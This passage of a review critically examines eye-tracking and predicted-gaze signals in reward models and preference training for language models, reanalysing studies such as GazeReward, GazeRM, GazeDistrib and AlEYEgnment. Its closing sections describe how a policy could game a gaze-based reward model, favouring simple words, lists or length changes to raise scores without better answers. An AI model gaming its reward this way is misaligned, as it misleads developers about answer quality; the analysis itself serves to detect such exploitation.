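| FFD | 0.18 (57%) | 0.22 (59%) | 0.20 (58%) | 0.19 (58%) |
| nFix | 0.17 (57%) | 0.06 (52%) | 0.25 (60%) | 0.01 (50%) |

The percentages show how often one would pick the preferred response by always choosing the one with the lower value. If the differences within pairs follow a normal distribution, this share is

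$$P = \Phi(|d|),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For total reading time, the rule would be right about 58% of the time with measured gaze and 55% with predicted gaze. Reading times have a long upper tail, so the true shares could differ somewhat. GazeReward's text-only models reached about 66% on their own OASST1 test pairs, but a weak feature can still help if it contains information that a model has missed.

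All six measured differences are statistically significant. Of the predicted differences, only those in total reading time and first fixation duration are significant on the full set, and none is significant on the 107 pairs, though first fixation duration is close (p = 0.051).

The lack of a significant result on the smaller set is weak evidence against predicted gaze, because a test with 107 pairs would detect a true effect of 0.12 for predicted total reading time only about a quarter of the time. The gap between measured and predicted gaze is also uncertain. For total reading time on the full set, the two effects differ by 0.08, and each has a standard error of about 0.055. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues describe the predicted differences as less pronounced but report no test of the gap. For first fixation duration on the full set, the predicted difference is slightly larger than the measured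 one.

### Whose preference the labels record

"Preferred" and "rejected" here refer to the original OASST1 labels, not the participants' choices. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues kept those labels because developers would use them to train a model. In an appendix, they report that the participants' choices matched the labels in only 58% of trials. Across the eight groups of three participants, the match rate ranged from 42% to 70%.

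Readers therefore preferred the "rejected" response in 42% of trials. If gaze depended only on the reader's own choice, and sorting the responses by that choice gave a $d$ of 0.5, sorting them by the OASST1 labels would leave only 58% − 42% = 16% of the difference, or a $d$ of about 0.1. The measured $d$ for total reading time is 0.20, so part of the difference probably comes from properties of the responses that affect readers whichever one they prefer. A gaze predictor could in principle learn these effects, but so could a model that receives only the text.

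The unanimous pairs do not solve this problem. The paper says they have unanimous annotations from all three participants, but this may mean only that all three judged each pair, not that they made the same choice. Some figure captions describe the subset as trials read by three participants. In one group, the subset has ten pairs and the choices match the OASST1 labels 44% of the time. If all three readers had agreed on every pair, the match could be 40% or 50% but not 44%.

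The dataset is public, so researchers could sort the responses by each reader's own choice to see whether people read the answers they prefer differently from the ones they reject.

### Longer answers and skimming

The chosen responses were longer than the rejected ones. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report a $d$ of 3.37 for the number of words, which looks enormous beside the values for gaze. But this figure compares averages for the 24 participants, and averaging over 30 pairs removes most of the variation between pairs. If participants differed only because they judged different pairs, the value for a single pair would be about

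$$\frac{3.37}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 0.62.$$

By a rough estimate, always choosing the longer response would then be right about 73% of the time. That is much higher than any percentage in the table and close to the accuracy of GazeReward's best models on other OASST1 pairs, so testing on responses of equal length would be especially useful for OASST1.

The chosen responses had slightly longer words (a reported $d$ of 0.63, or about 0.12 for a single pair), so word length cannot explain their lower reading times.

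Skimming is a more plausible explanation. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people to choose between chatbot responses, with three people judging each of 1,000 pairs. Participants moved the mouse over blurred text to reveal the words, which let the researchers estimate reading times without an eye-tracker. Participants skipped the later parts of responses disproportionately often. These responses averaged 136 words, more than twice the average in OASST-ETC, so OASST-ETC readers probably had less reason to skim.

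Skipping words would directly lower the number of fixations per word, but probably not the other two measures. In OASST-ETC, people fixated 49% of the words and made 0.78 fixations per word overall, or about 1.6 per fixated word. At 0.34 seconds per fixation, that is about 0.54 seconds per fixated word, close to the reported average total reading time of 0.53 seconds. Counting skipped words as zero would give only about 0.27 seconds, so the reported average seems to cover only fixated words. Skimming could then explain the lower total reading time of the chosen responses only if people also spent less time on the words they did look at.

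Rereading of short answers could produce the same pattern. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) found that people reach the end of a short chatbot response quickly and then reread it, which adds fixations to words they have already read. Since the rejected responses in OASST-ETC were shorter, rereading could have raised the time per word on them even if readers had no opinion about their quality. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues do not report a comparison that holds length constant.

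### Why the predicted differences may be smaller

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues attribute the weaker differences in predicted gaze to the predictor's training data, which was small and came from other reading tasks. They suggest that the small dataset may not cover the vocabulary of the responses. The difference in tasks is the more convincing explanation, because RoBERTa had already learned a large vocabulary from ordinary text.

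They suggest training predictors on OASST-ETC. Its annotated responses contain about 37,700 words, twice as many as Li and Rudzicz used, but its averages across readers are much noisier because each response had only about two readers. Under the same noise assumptions as in the earlier comparison of corpora, only about a fifth of the variation in these averages would reflect real differences between words.

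The predicted values may also partly reflect punctuation. When the tokenizer splits a word shown on screen in two, the researchers add the predictions for the parts. In their example, "unbelievable" has a predicted total reading time of 10.25 and the question mark after it has 2.5, so "unbelievable?" gets 12.75. Adding first fixation durations makes little sense, because a reader has only one first fixation on a word. If the shorter, rejected responses had more punctuation per word, this rule would raise their predicted values. It may particularly affect first fixation duration, the feature on which predicted gaze does best.

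The predictor also processed each response separately and without its prompt, so its predictions could not account for whether a sentence answered the question or contradicted the other response. Better reading data alone would not remove this limitation.

The study also compared how heavily language models weight each word with how long people looked at it. Three existing reward models matched the readers more closely when the models also received the prompt. But preference training did not generally bring models closer to human reading. The base version of Llama 3.1 mostly matched the readers better than its instruction-tuned version and a reward model built on it. Part of the match may reflect word length, because the researchers added up a model's attention over all the tokens in a word, and long words tend to have more tokens.

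### The direction depends on the experiment

He and colleagues also related measured gaze to the quality of chatbot answers, and found the opposite pattern for reading speed. Higher-rated texts received more viewing time per pixel. They had hypothesized that better texts would receive less, but they describe the result as supporting that hypothesis. Total fixation time, by contrast, was lower for better texts, and backward eye movements were more frequent.

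The readers' judgements matched the existing labels 80% of the time, far more often than in OASST-ETC. But the experiment used only 39 texts, and the statistical models don't account for differences between individual texts, only between readers and between the language models that wrote the texts. Because many people read each text, a few unusual texts could make a relationship look more certain than it is. The public data repository, *GREAT*, includes the length, frequency and surprisal of every word, which researchers could use to test whether gaze still predicts quality after accounting for word difficulty.

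De Langis and colleagues found that people went back to the response they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials and to the rejected one in 25.4%. Among those who reread any part of the task, 74% returned to their chosen response last, perhaps to check it before confirming. In OASST-ETC, participants read the responses one after the other, so they had less opportunity to go back to one.

Longer reading time can mean that a sentence is hard, that the reader doubts a claim, or that the reader has found the better answer and is checking it. A reward model can't distinguish between these cases using only total reading time.

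### Gaze and mouse movements in chatbot conversations

Chang and colleagues measured gaze in a more ordinary setting. Workers on a crowdsourcing site chose topics they wanted to learn about, asked chatbots questions and rated the replies, while the website recorded their mouse movements and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. The final dataset has 59 workers and 1,336 questions. For 695 of the questions, the worker saw two responses side by side and chose one.

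The researchers trained models to predict these choices. ModernBERT, a language model, received the text. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, instead received measures such as the time the person spent on each response, how far they read, and the response's length.

| Model | Input | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no extra training | Text | 53.0 |
| ModernBERT base | Text | 55.5 ± 3.5 |
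| ModernBERT base | Text and selected features | 59.0 ± 1.9 |
| Random forest | All features | 60.7 ± 0.7 |
| Random forest | Selected features without mouse | 60.9 ± 1.3 |
| Random forest | Selected features without gaze | 62.7 ± 1.0 |
| Random forest | Selected features | 64.2 ± 1.0 |

The 64% that Chang and colleagues emphasise, up from 55%, is probably too high because they selected the 50 most useful features with a random forest trained on the whole dataset, including the choices they later used for testing. The version with all features avoids this problem and reaches 60.7%. Adding the selected features to ModernBERT, a setup closer to GazeReward's, raised accuracy by about 3.5 points, but the uncertainty is too large to rule out chance.

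Mouse movements contributed more than gaze. People have to move the mouse to scroll through a long response, so its movements show how far they read. They tended to read further in the response they preferred. Gaze was more useful for short responses, which need no scrolling.

The researchers then used the predicted choices to train eight small language models with DPO, and GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10. The average improvement was 0.35 points without gaze features, 0.19 with both gaze and mouse, and 0.12 with text alone. Webcam gaze slightly improved the prediction of choices but reduced the benefit in training, possibly because the models learned from noise in the gaze data.

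### Gaze while choosing between images

Better equipment and a simpler comparison gave higher accuracy. In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people a text prompt with two AI-generated images side by side. They made 1,800 choices in total while a tracker recorded their gaze 250 times per second.

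A model that used all the gaze measures predicted the chosen image with 75% accuracy. Using only which image the person looked at last gave 76%. This is expected because people's eyes move towards their choice in about the last second before they press the key, and by the time they press it, they are looking at the chosen image about 80% of the time.

Without the location of the last fixation, accuracy fell to 68% (95% confidence interval 61% to 74%). Papadopoulos and colleagues take this as evidence that the preference shows throughout the trial. However, the model still received the total viewing time for each image, which includes the final second. If the share of time on the chosen image rises steadily from 50% to 80% during that second, the chosen image gets about 0.65 seconds and the other 0.35. This 0.30-second difference is larger than the 0.17-second difference over the whole trial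 (2.30 against 2.13 seconds). The final second could therefore account for much of the remaining signal.

The study has no model that predicts the choice from the images alone, so it doesn't show how much gaze improves prediction beyond the images' content. It tests its model on people whose data was not used in training, which is stricter than the test Chang and colleagues describe. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider it premature to learn preferences from gaze alone, because asking people is nearly as quick.

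They see more promise in using gaze to estimate how sure people are. The number of gaze switches between the images distinguished confident choices from less confident ones with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing the more common category. Developers could give uncertain labels less weight when training a reward model. GazeReward's predictors cannot supply this signal because they process one response at a time and don't represent switches between responses.

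### Two readers who disagree

A predicted value also belongs to a text and not to a person. Suppose two people read the same pair of answers, and each spends more time per word on the answer they go on to reject:

| | Time per word on A (ms) | Time per word on B (ms) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 240 | 300 | A |
| Second reader | 300 | 240 | B |
| Average | 270 | 270 | none |

The rule "choose the faster answer" predicts both choices correctly when it uses each reader's own times, but averaging the times across readers removes the difference between A and B. A gaze predictor that learned these averages perfectly would give A and B the same value, so its output would not help predict either choice.

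A predictor that gave A and B different values would favour the same answer for both readers and be wrong about one of them.

This loss matters most when readers disagree, as they did in OASST-ETC, or when their reading habits differ. De Langis and colleagues found that most of their annotators reread in some trials but not others, and that how often they did so varied widely. Chang and colleagues found that some readers read steadily to the end, others turned back partway, and some barely read the response.

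A predictor that also received information about the reader could separate the two, but the reward model would then need to be given the reader for whom it was scoring the answer. The reader's identity alone may not be enough, since Chang and colleagues found no benefit from adding the identities of their five most active users to the random forest.

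## Predicted gaze in policy training

GazeReward's reward models ranked existing answers. In policy training, the chatbot writes the answers itself, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. A flaw that lowers a reward model's accuracy by a point on a fixed test set can become more serious, because the chatbot learns to produce whatever text the reward model overrates.

Galliamov and colleagues used predicted gaze in policy training in 2025. They used GazeReward's design as a source of rewards and tried a new method that leaves the score unchanged and uses predicted gaze to divide it among the answer's tokens.

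### PPO and GRPO

The policy is the language model being trained. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and another network, the critic, estimates the remaining reward after each token. When the reward is higher than the critic's estimate, the update makes the answer's tokens more probable. PPO limits the size of each update to keep training stable. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. It generates several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average.

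Training usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, write the reward for token $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens as

$$R_t = -\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t=T\\ 0 & \text{if } t<T\end{cases}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy's probability for the token and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the reward falls by 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07 points, each time the policy generates a token that is twice as probable under the policy as under the original model.

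The reward model's score $r$ arrives only with the last token, so it is hard to tell which tokens contributed to it. In a common PPO setting, each token passes 95% of the credit back to the one before. A token 100 places from the end then directly receives $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, of the score. The rest of its credit depends on the critic's estimates, which are poor early in training. Spreading the score over the answer by any rule should therefore speed up learning.

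### GazeRM and GazeDistrib

For GazeRM, the gaze-augmented reward model, Galliamov and colleagues followed GazeReward and trained Mistral 7B with GazeConcat and all five reading measures.

GazeDistrib takes the score $R$ from an ordinary reward model and gives token $i$ the share

$$r_i = R\,\frac{e^{t_i}}{e^{t_1}+e^{t_2}+\dots+e^{t_n}},$$

where $t_i$ is the token's predicted total reading time. The method adapts an idea from Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, who divided the score according to the attention weights in the reward model's last layer.

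Galliamov and colleagues describe the shares as proportionally larger for tokens with longer reading times. But the formula is exponential, so the shares depend on the units. Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the third takes four times as long to read as the first:

| Predicted reading times | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 28.9% | 32.0% | 39.1% |
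| 1, 2, 4 | 4.2% | 11.4% | 84.4% |
| 10, 20, 40 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| Proportional shares, in any units | 14.3% | 28.6% | 57.1% |

The preprint doesn't give the scale of the reading times. It cites the GECO and ZuCo papers, which describe reading corpora, as the source of its gaze models. In examples from the GazeReward and OASST-ETC papers, the RoBERTa predictor gives "astrophotography" a total reading time of 24.53 and "unbelievable" 10.25. On that scale, "astrophotography" would get about 1.6 million times as much reward as "unbelievable", and a single long word could receive nearly the whole score.

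The averages by part of speech in the same preprint range from 0.01 to 0.27, which suggests a much smaller scale. If GazeDistrib used values like these, a typical verb would get only 29% more than the word "to", and the split would be nearly even.

The shares add up to 1 on any scale, so the total reward for an answer is always $R$. *RED* (2024), which also divides a reward among tokens, cites the general result that two tasks have the same optimal policy if they differ only in how they distribute the same expected reward. Chan and colleagues prove an equivalent result for their attention weights. So in theory GazeDistrib doesn't change which policy is best, but random shares wouldn't change it either. The result assumes that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The result doesn't apply to GazeRM, which changes the score itself.

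### Faster training, similar final scores

Galliamov and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on prompts from OASST2 and an instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA 7B on prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of 161,000 preference pairs. Scores from different reward models are not comparable, so they evaluated all the policies with a third one, a DeBERTa reward model from OpenAssistant that they had not used for training. The final scores below are gains over the policy's starting point, averaged over three runs.

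| | LLaMA: steps to convergence | LLaMA: final score | Mistral: steps to convergence | Mistral: final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 41.40 ± 0.21 | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 53.40 ± 0.29 | 1.21 ± 0.15 |
| GazeRM | 28.33 ± 0.54 | 1.19 ± 0.10 | 29.20 ± 0.95 | 1.10 ± 0.31 |
| GazeDistrib | 22.33 ± 1.02 | 1.22 ± 0.12 | 30.60 ± 0.73 | 1.16 ± 0.25 |

Predicted gaze cut the number of steps by 32% to 46%. The final scores were about equal, with both gaze methods slightly ahead on LLaMA and slightly behind on Mistral. If the Bradley-Terry formula applies to these scores, a gain of 1.09 means the held-out model would prefer the trained policy's answer to the original one about 75% of the time, and a gain of 1.22 means it would do so 77% of the time.

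GazeRM's final scores are disappointing given the GazeReward results. If predicted gaze makes a reward model clearly better at recognising the answers people prefer, it should produce a better chatbot, but GazeRM did not clearly do so on either dataset. The preprint doesn't report its reward models' preference accuracy, so the gaze version may not have been more accurate.

The speed-up is large compared with the variation between runs, but it is hard to interpret because the preprint doesn't define convergence. Four of the six averages can't come from three runs that each converged at a whole number of steps, since such averages end in .00, .33 or .67. Galliamov and colleagues also searched over learning rates and batch sizes but didn't list the values they chose. If the gaze methods used a higher learning rate, that alone could reduce the number of steps.

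Galliamov and colleagues report that GRPO training was about 1.3 times faster with gaze, based on a plot of the rewards during training, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With PPO, the same kind of plot showed no significant difference between the methods for one of the two policies, and they concluded that scores from the held-out model are more reliable. Standard GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same credit, and they don't explain how GazeDistrib changes this.

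### Gaze or any dense reward

Unlike ordinary training, GazeDistrib gives a reward at every token and gives larger rewards to words with longer predicted reading times. The preprint doesn't compare this method with splitting the reward equally across tokens, shuffling the reading times or using Chan and colleagues' attention weights, so its results can't separate the effects of these two changes.

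Two studies without gaze data did test equal shares. Chan and colleagues compared equal shares with their attention weights, and Cao and colleagues compared them with Shapley values. A phrase's Shapley value measures how much the phrase changes the reward model's score, averaged over many combinations of the answer's other phrases.

| | Whole score at the end | Equal shares | Attention weights or Shapley values |
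|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues: film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Chan and colleagues: summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Chan and colleagues: dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| Cao and colleagues: film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Cao and colleagues: summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Cao and colleagues: dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Chan and colleagues' dialogue experiment, which used an OpenLLaMA 7B policy and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, is close to Galliamov and colleagues' first experiment. Dividing the score equally among tokens achieved 86% of the gain from dividing it by attention weights, which suggests that most of the benefit came from having a reward at every token. However, Cao and colleagues used the same base model and data and found that equal division did worse than leaving the score at the end.

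Different measurements may explain some of this disagreement. Chan and colleagues report the average reward during training, which favours methods that learn quickly, while Cao and colleagues report the reward of the finished policy. Equal shares could speed up early training and still lead to a lower final reward. Cao and colleagues also report a spread of 0.00 over five runs for both dialogue results, which is implausibly small for reinforcement learning.

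In all six comparisons the more selective split scored highest, so it can matter which tokens get the reward. But attention weights and Shapley values come from the reward model and depend on what affects its score, unlike predicted reading time. On film reviews, training with attention weights reached the best reward of ordinary training in fewer than half as many steps, so a speed-up like GazeDistrib's is also possible without gaze.

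Reading times also have a weakness that Chan and colleagues acknowledge for attention weights. Neither can be negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the total. Cao and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a film, which says some scenes were "initially disturbing to sit through" but contributed to a "powerful and moving story". A positive review earns a positive score, so GazeDistrib would reward "disturbing" too, and probably more than most of the short words around it. Shapley values can give such words negative shares.

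GazeRM gives its whole score at the end, so a dense reward can't explain why the policy trains faster with it. Its scores may be more useful, or they may differ in scale. If GazeRM's scores are twice as far apart as those of the text-only reward model, the penalty for drifting away from the original model counts half as much relative to the reward. The policy could then change faster even if both reward models rank all answers in the same order. Rescaling the two sets of scores to the same spread would test this.

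### Gaze in direct preference optimisation

DPO has no reward model that could take gaze as an input, so researchers have to add gaze through the preference data or by changing the loss. DPO uses the usual pairwise loss, but replaces the reward of a response with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which measures how much more probable the response is under the policy than under the reference model.

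In their work on sentiment, Kiegeland and colleagues used eye-tracking as implicit feedback to construct preference data. They conclude that gaze can be a valuable signal for tuning and present the study as a reason to try it on other tasks.

Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025), in *AlEYEgnment*, took the second route. Their task was to decide whether a sentence is grammatical. The training data were 153 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, with eye movements from 38 people who each read one sentence of every pair. For each pair, they added this term to the DPO loss:

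$$\ell = \cos(h_1,h_0)\,\lVert g_1-g_0\rVert$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_0$ are the policy's vectors for the two sentences, and $g_1$ and $g_0$ contain the reading measures. The cosine is near 1 when the policy represents the sentences similarly. If the cosine is 0.9, the term is 1.8 when the distance between the reading measures is 2, but only 0.45 when the distance is 0.5. Training therefore pushes the policy harder to separate two sentences if people read them differently.

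Bondar and colleagues trained several versions of Mistral 7B and tested them on new sentences without gaze data. The scores are Matthews correlations, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect classification.

| Training | Sentences similar to the training data | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.473 | 0.428 |
| DPO, text only | 0.460 | 0.406 |
| DPO with the cosine term alone | 0.471 | 0.452 |
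| Individual human gaze, all measures | 0.510 | 0.502 |
| Individual human gaze, counts only | 0.499 | 0.496 |
| Averaged human gaze, all measures | 0.490 | 0.455 |
| Averaged human gaze, counts only | 0.472 | 0.436 |
| Averaged human and synthetic gaze, counts only | 0.471 | 0.446 |

Human gaze gave the best results, while synthetic gaze hardly helped. The synthetic gaze came from Eyettention, which generated scanpaths but no fixation durations for 30 additional sentence pairs, so the fair comparison is between the last two rows. Between them, the score fell by 0.001 on similar sentences and rose by 0.010 on the others. The version with the cosine term and no gaze did as well or slightly better. Bondar and colleagues attribute the weak result partly to the small amount of synthetic data and the missing durations. They did not test synthetic gaze on its own.

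The benefit of human gaze is also less certain than the table suggests. Nobody read both sentences of a pair, so each difference in the individual version compares two people, one of whom may be a slow reader. Averaging should remove this noise, yet it lowered the scores, possibly because the individual version draws 20 pairs of readers for each sentence pair and treats them as separate training examples. This gives it 3,060 examples instead of 153, each with a somewhat different penalty. Shuffling the reading differences across sentence pairs would show whether the gain depends on how people read those particular sentences.

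*EYEMULATOR* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a method for training code models, comes closer to predicted gaze. It uses the eye movements of 27 programmers to estimate which kinds of code token people look at and in what order. From these statistics, the researchers generate artificial scanpaths for other code and give the tokens on the path more weight in training. A DPO-style loss also favours these tokens over the rest. The researchers report improvements in all 36 comparisons across six models and three tasks, but they selected the best runs. The weights also include a term for rare tokens that is unrelated to gaze, so a comparison with unweighted training doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the programmers' eye movements.

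### How a policy can change its own predicted gaze

The reward model can't influence predicted gaze on a fixed test set, but during policy training, the policy generates the text from which the gaze predictor computes reading times. If GazeRM gives higher scores to certain gaze features, the policy can increase its reward by writing text that produces them. It doesn't need access to the predictor, because training reinforces whatever wording scores well.

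The wording that the policy would gain from using depends on what GazeRM learned from the preference data. In OASST-ETC, the preferred responses had slightly shorter predicted reading times per word. A reward model that picked up this pattern would favour short, common words. That would often improve an answer, but "Take the pills with food" is easier to read than "Take ibuprofen with food" and doesn't name the drug. On other data, a reward model might learn that long reading times indicate expertise, and the policy would then gain by using technical vocabulary. With GazeConcat, the policy might also gain by changing the length of its answers, since the gaze block reveals their length.

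A policy could also exploit the predictor's mistakes, particularly on formatted text. If the predictor gives unusually low values to list markers and GazeRM rewards low values, the policy may write more lists even if people don't read them any faster.

GazeDistrib is less exposed to this problem. Gaze affects only how the score is divided among tokens, so a slow word can't raise an answer's total. Gaze can still change what the policy learns. If a fourth token with a reading time of 6 follows three tokens with times of 1, 2 and 4, the third token's share falls from 84% to 12%. The reward for a word therefore depends on words the policy has not yet written, which makes the reward harder for the critic to predict. If training discounts later rewards, the policy also gains by placing slow words near the beginning of a good answer.

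The penalty for drifting from the original model limits such changes, but a slight preference for easier words adds little to it at each token. Chan and colleagues warn that a method that optimises the reward more effectively could also make a policy exploit the reward model's flaws more. They found no sign that their method did so, though they had not explored the question fully. The same concern applies to faster training with gaze.

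Galliamov and colleagues' preprint does not report the length, vocabulary or readability of the trained policies' answers, so it is unknown whether any of these shifts occurred. Researchers could easily check by comparing the three policies' answers to the same prompts on word count, word length, word frequency and predicted reading time, both at the end of training and at equal final scores.

The held-out reward model doesn't use gaze, so if a policy had learned to exploit errors in the gaze predictor, its held-out score should have stalled or fallen. The similar final scores are evidence against severe exploitation. Galliamov and colleagues chose the held-out model partly to detect such exploitation.

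The held-out reward model can't detect flaws that it shares with the training reward model. If both overrate long answers, for example, a policy that writes longer answers will score higher on both. The held-out model agrees with people on only 69% of the HH-RLHF validation pairs, so the two models could share many such errors. An average score can also hide changes that cancel out, such as clearer wording combined with less precise content.

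Researchers could record people reading answers from GazeRM and from an ordinary policy to find out whether the policy has improved the text or exploited the gaze predictor. If GazeRM's answers have shorter predicted reading times than the ordinary policy's, but people take just as long to read them, the policy is exploiting the predictor.
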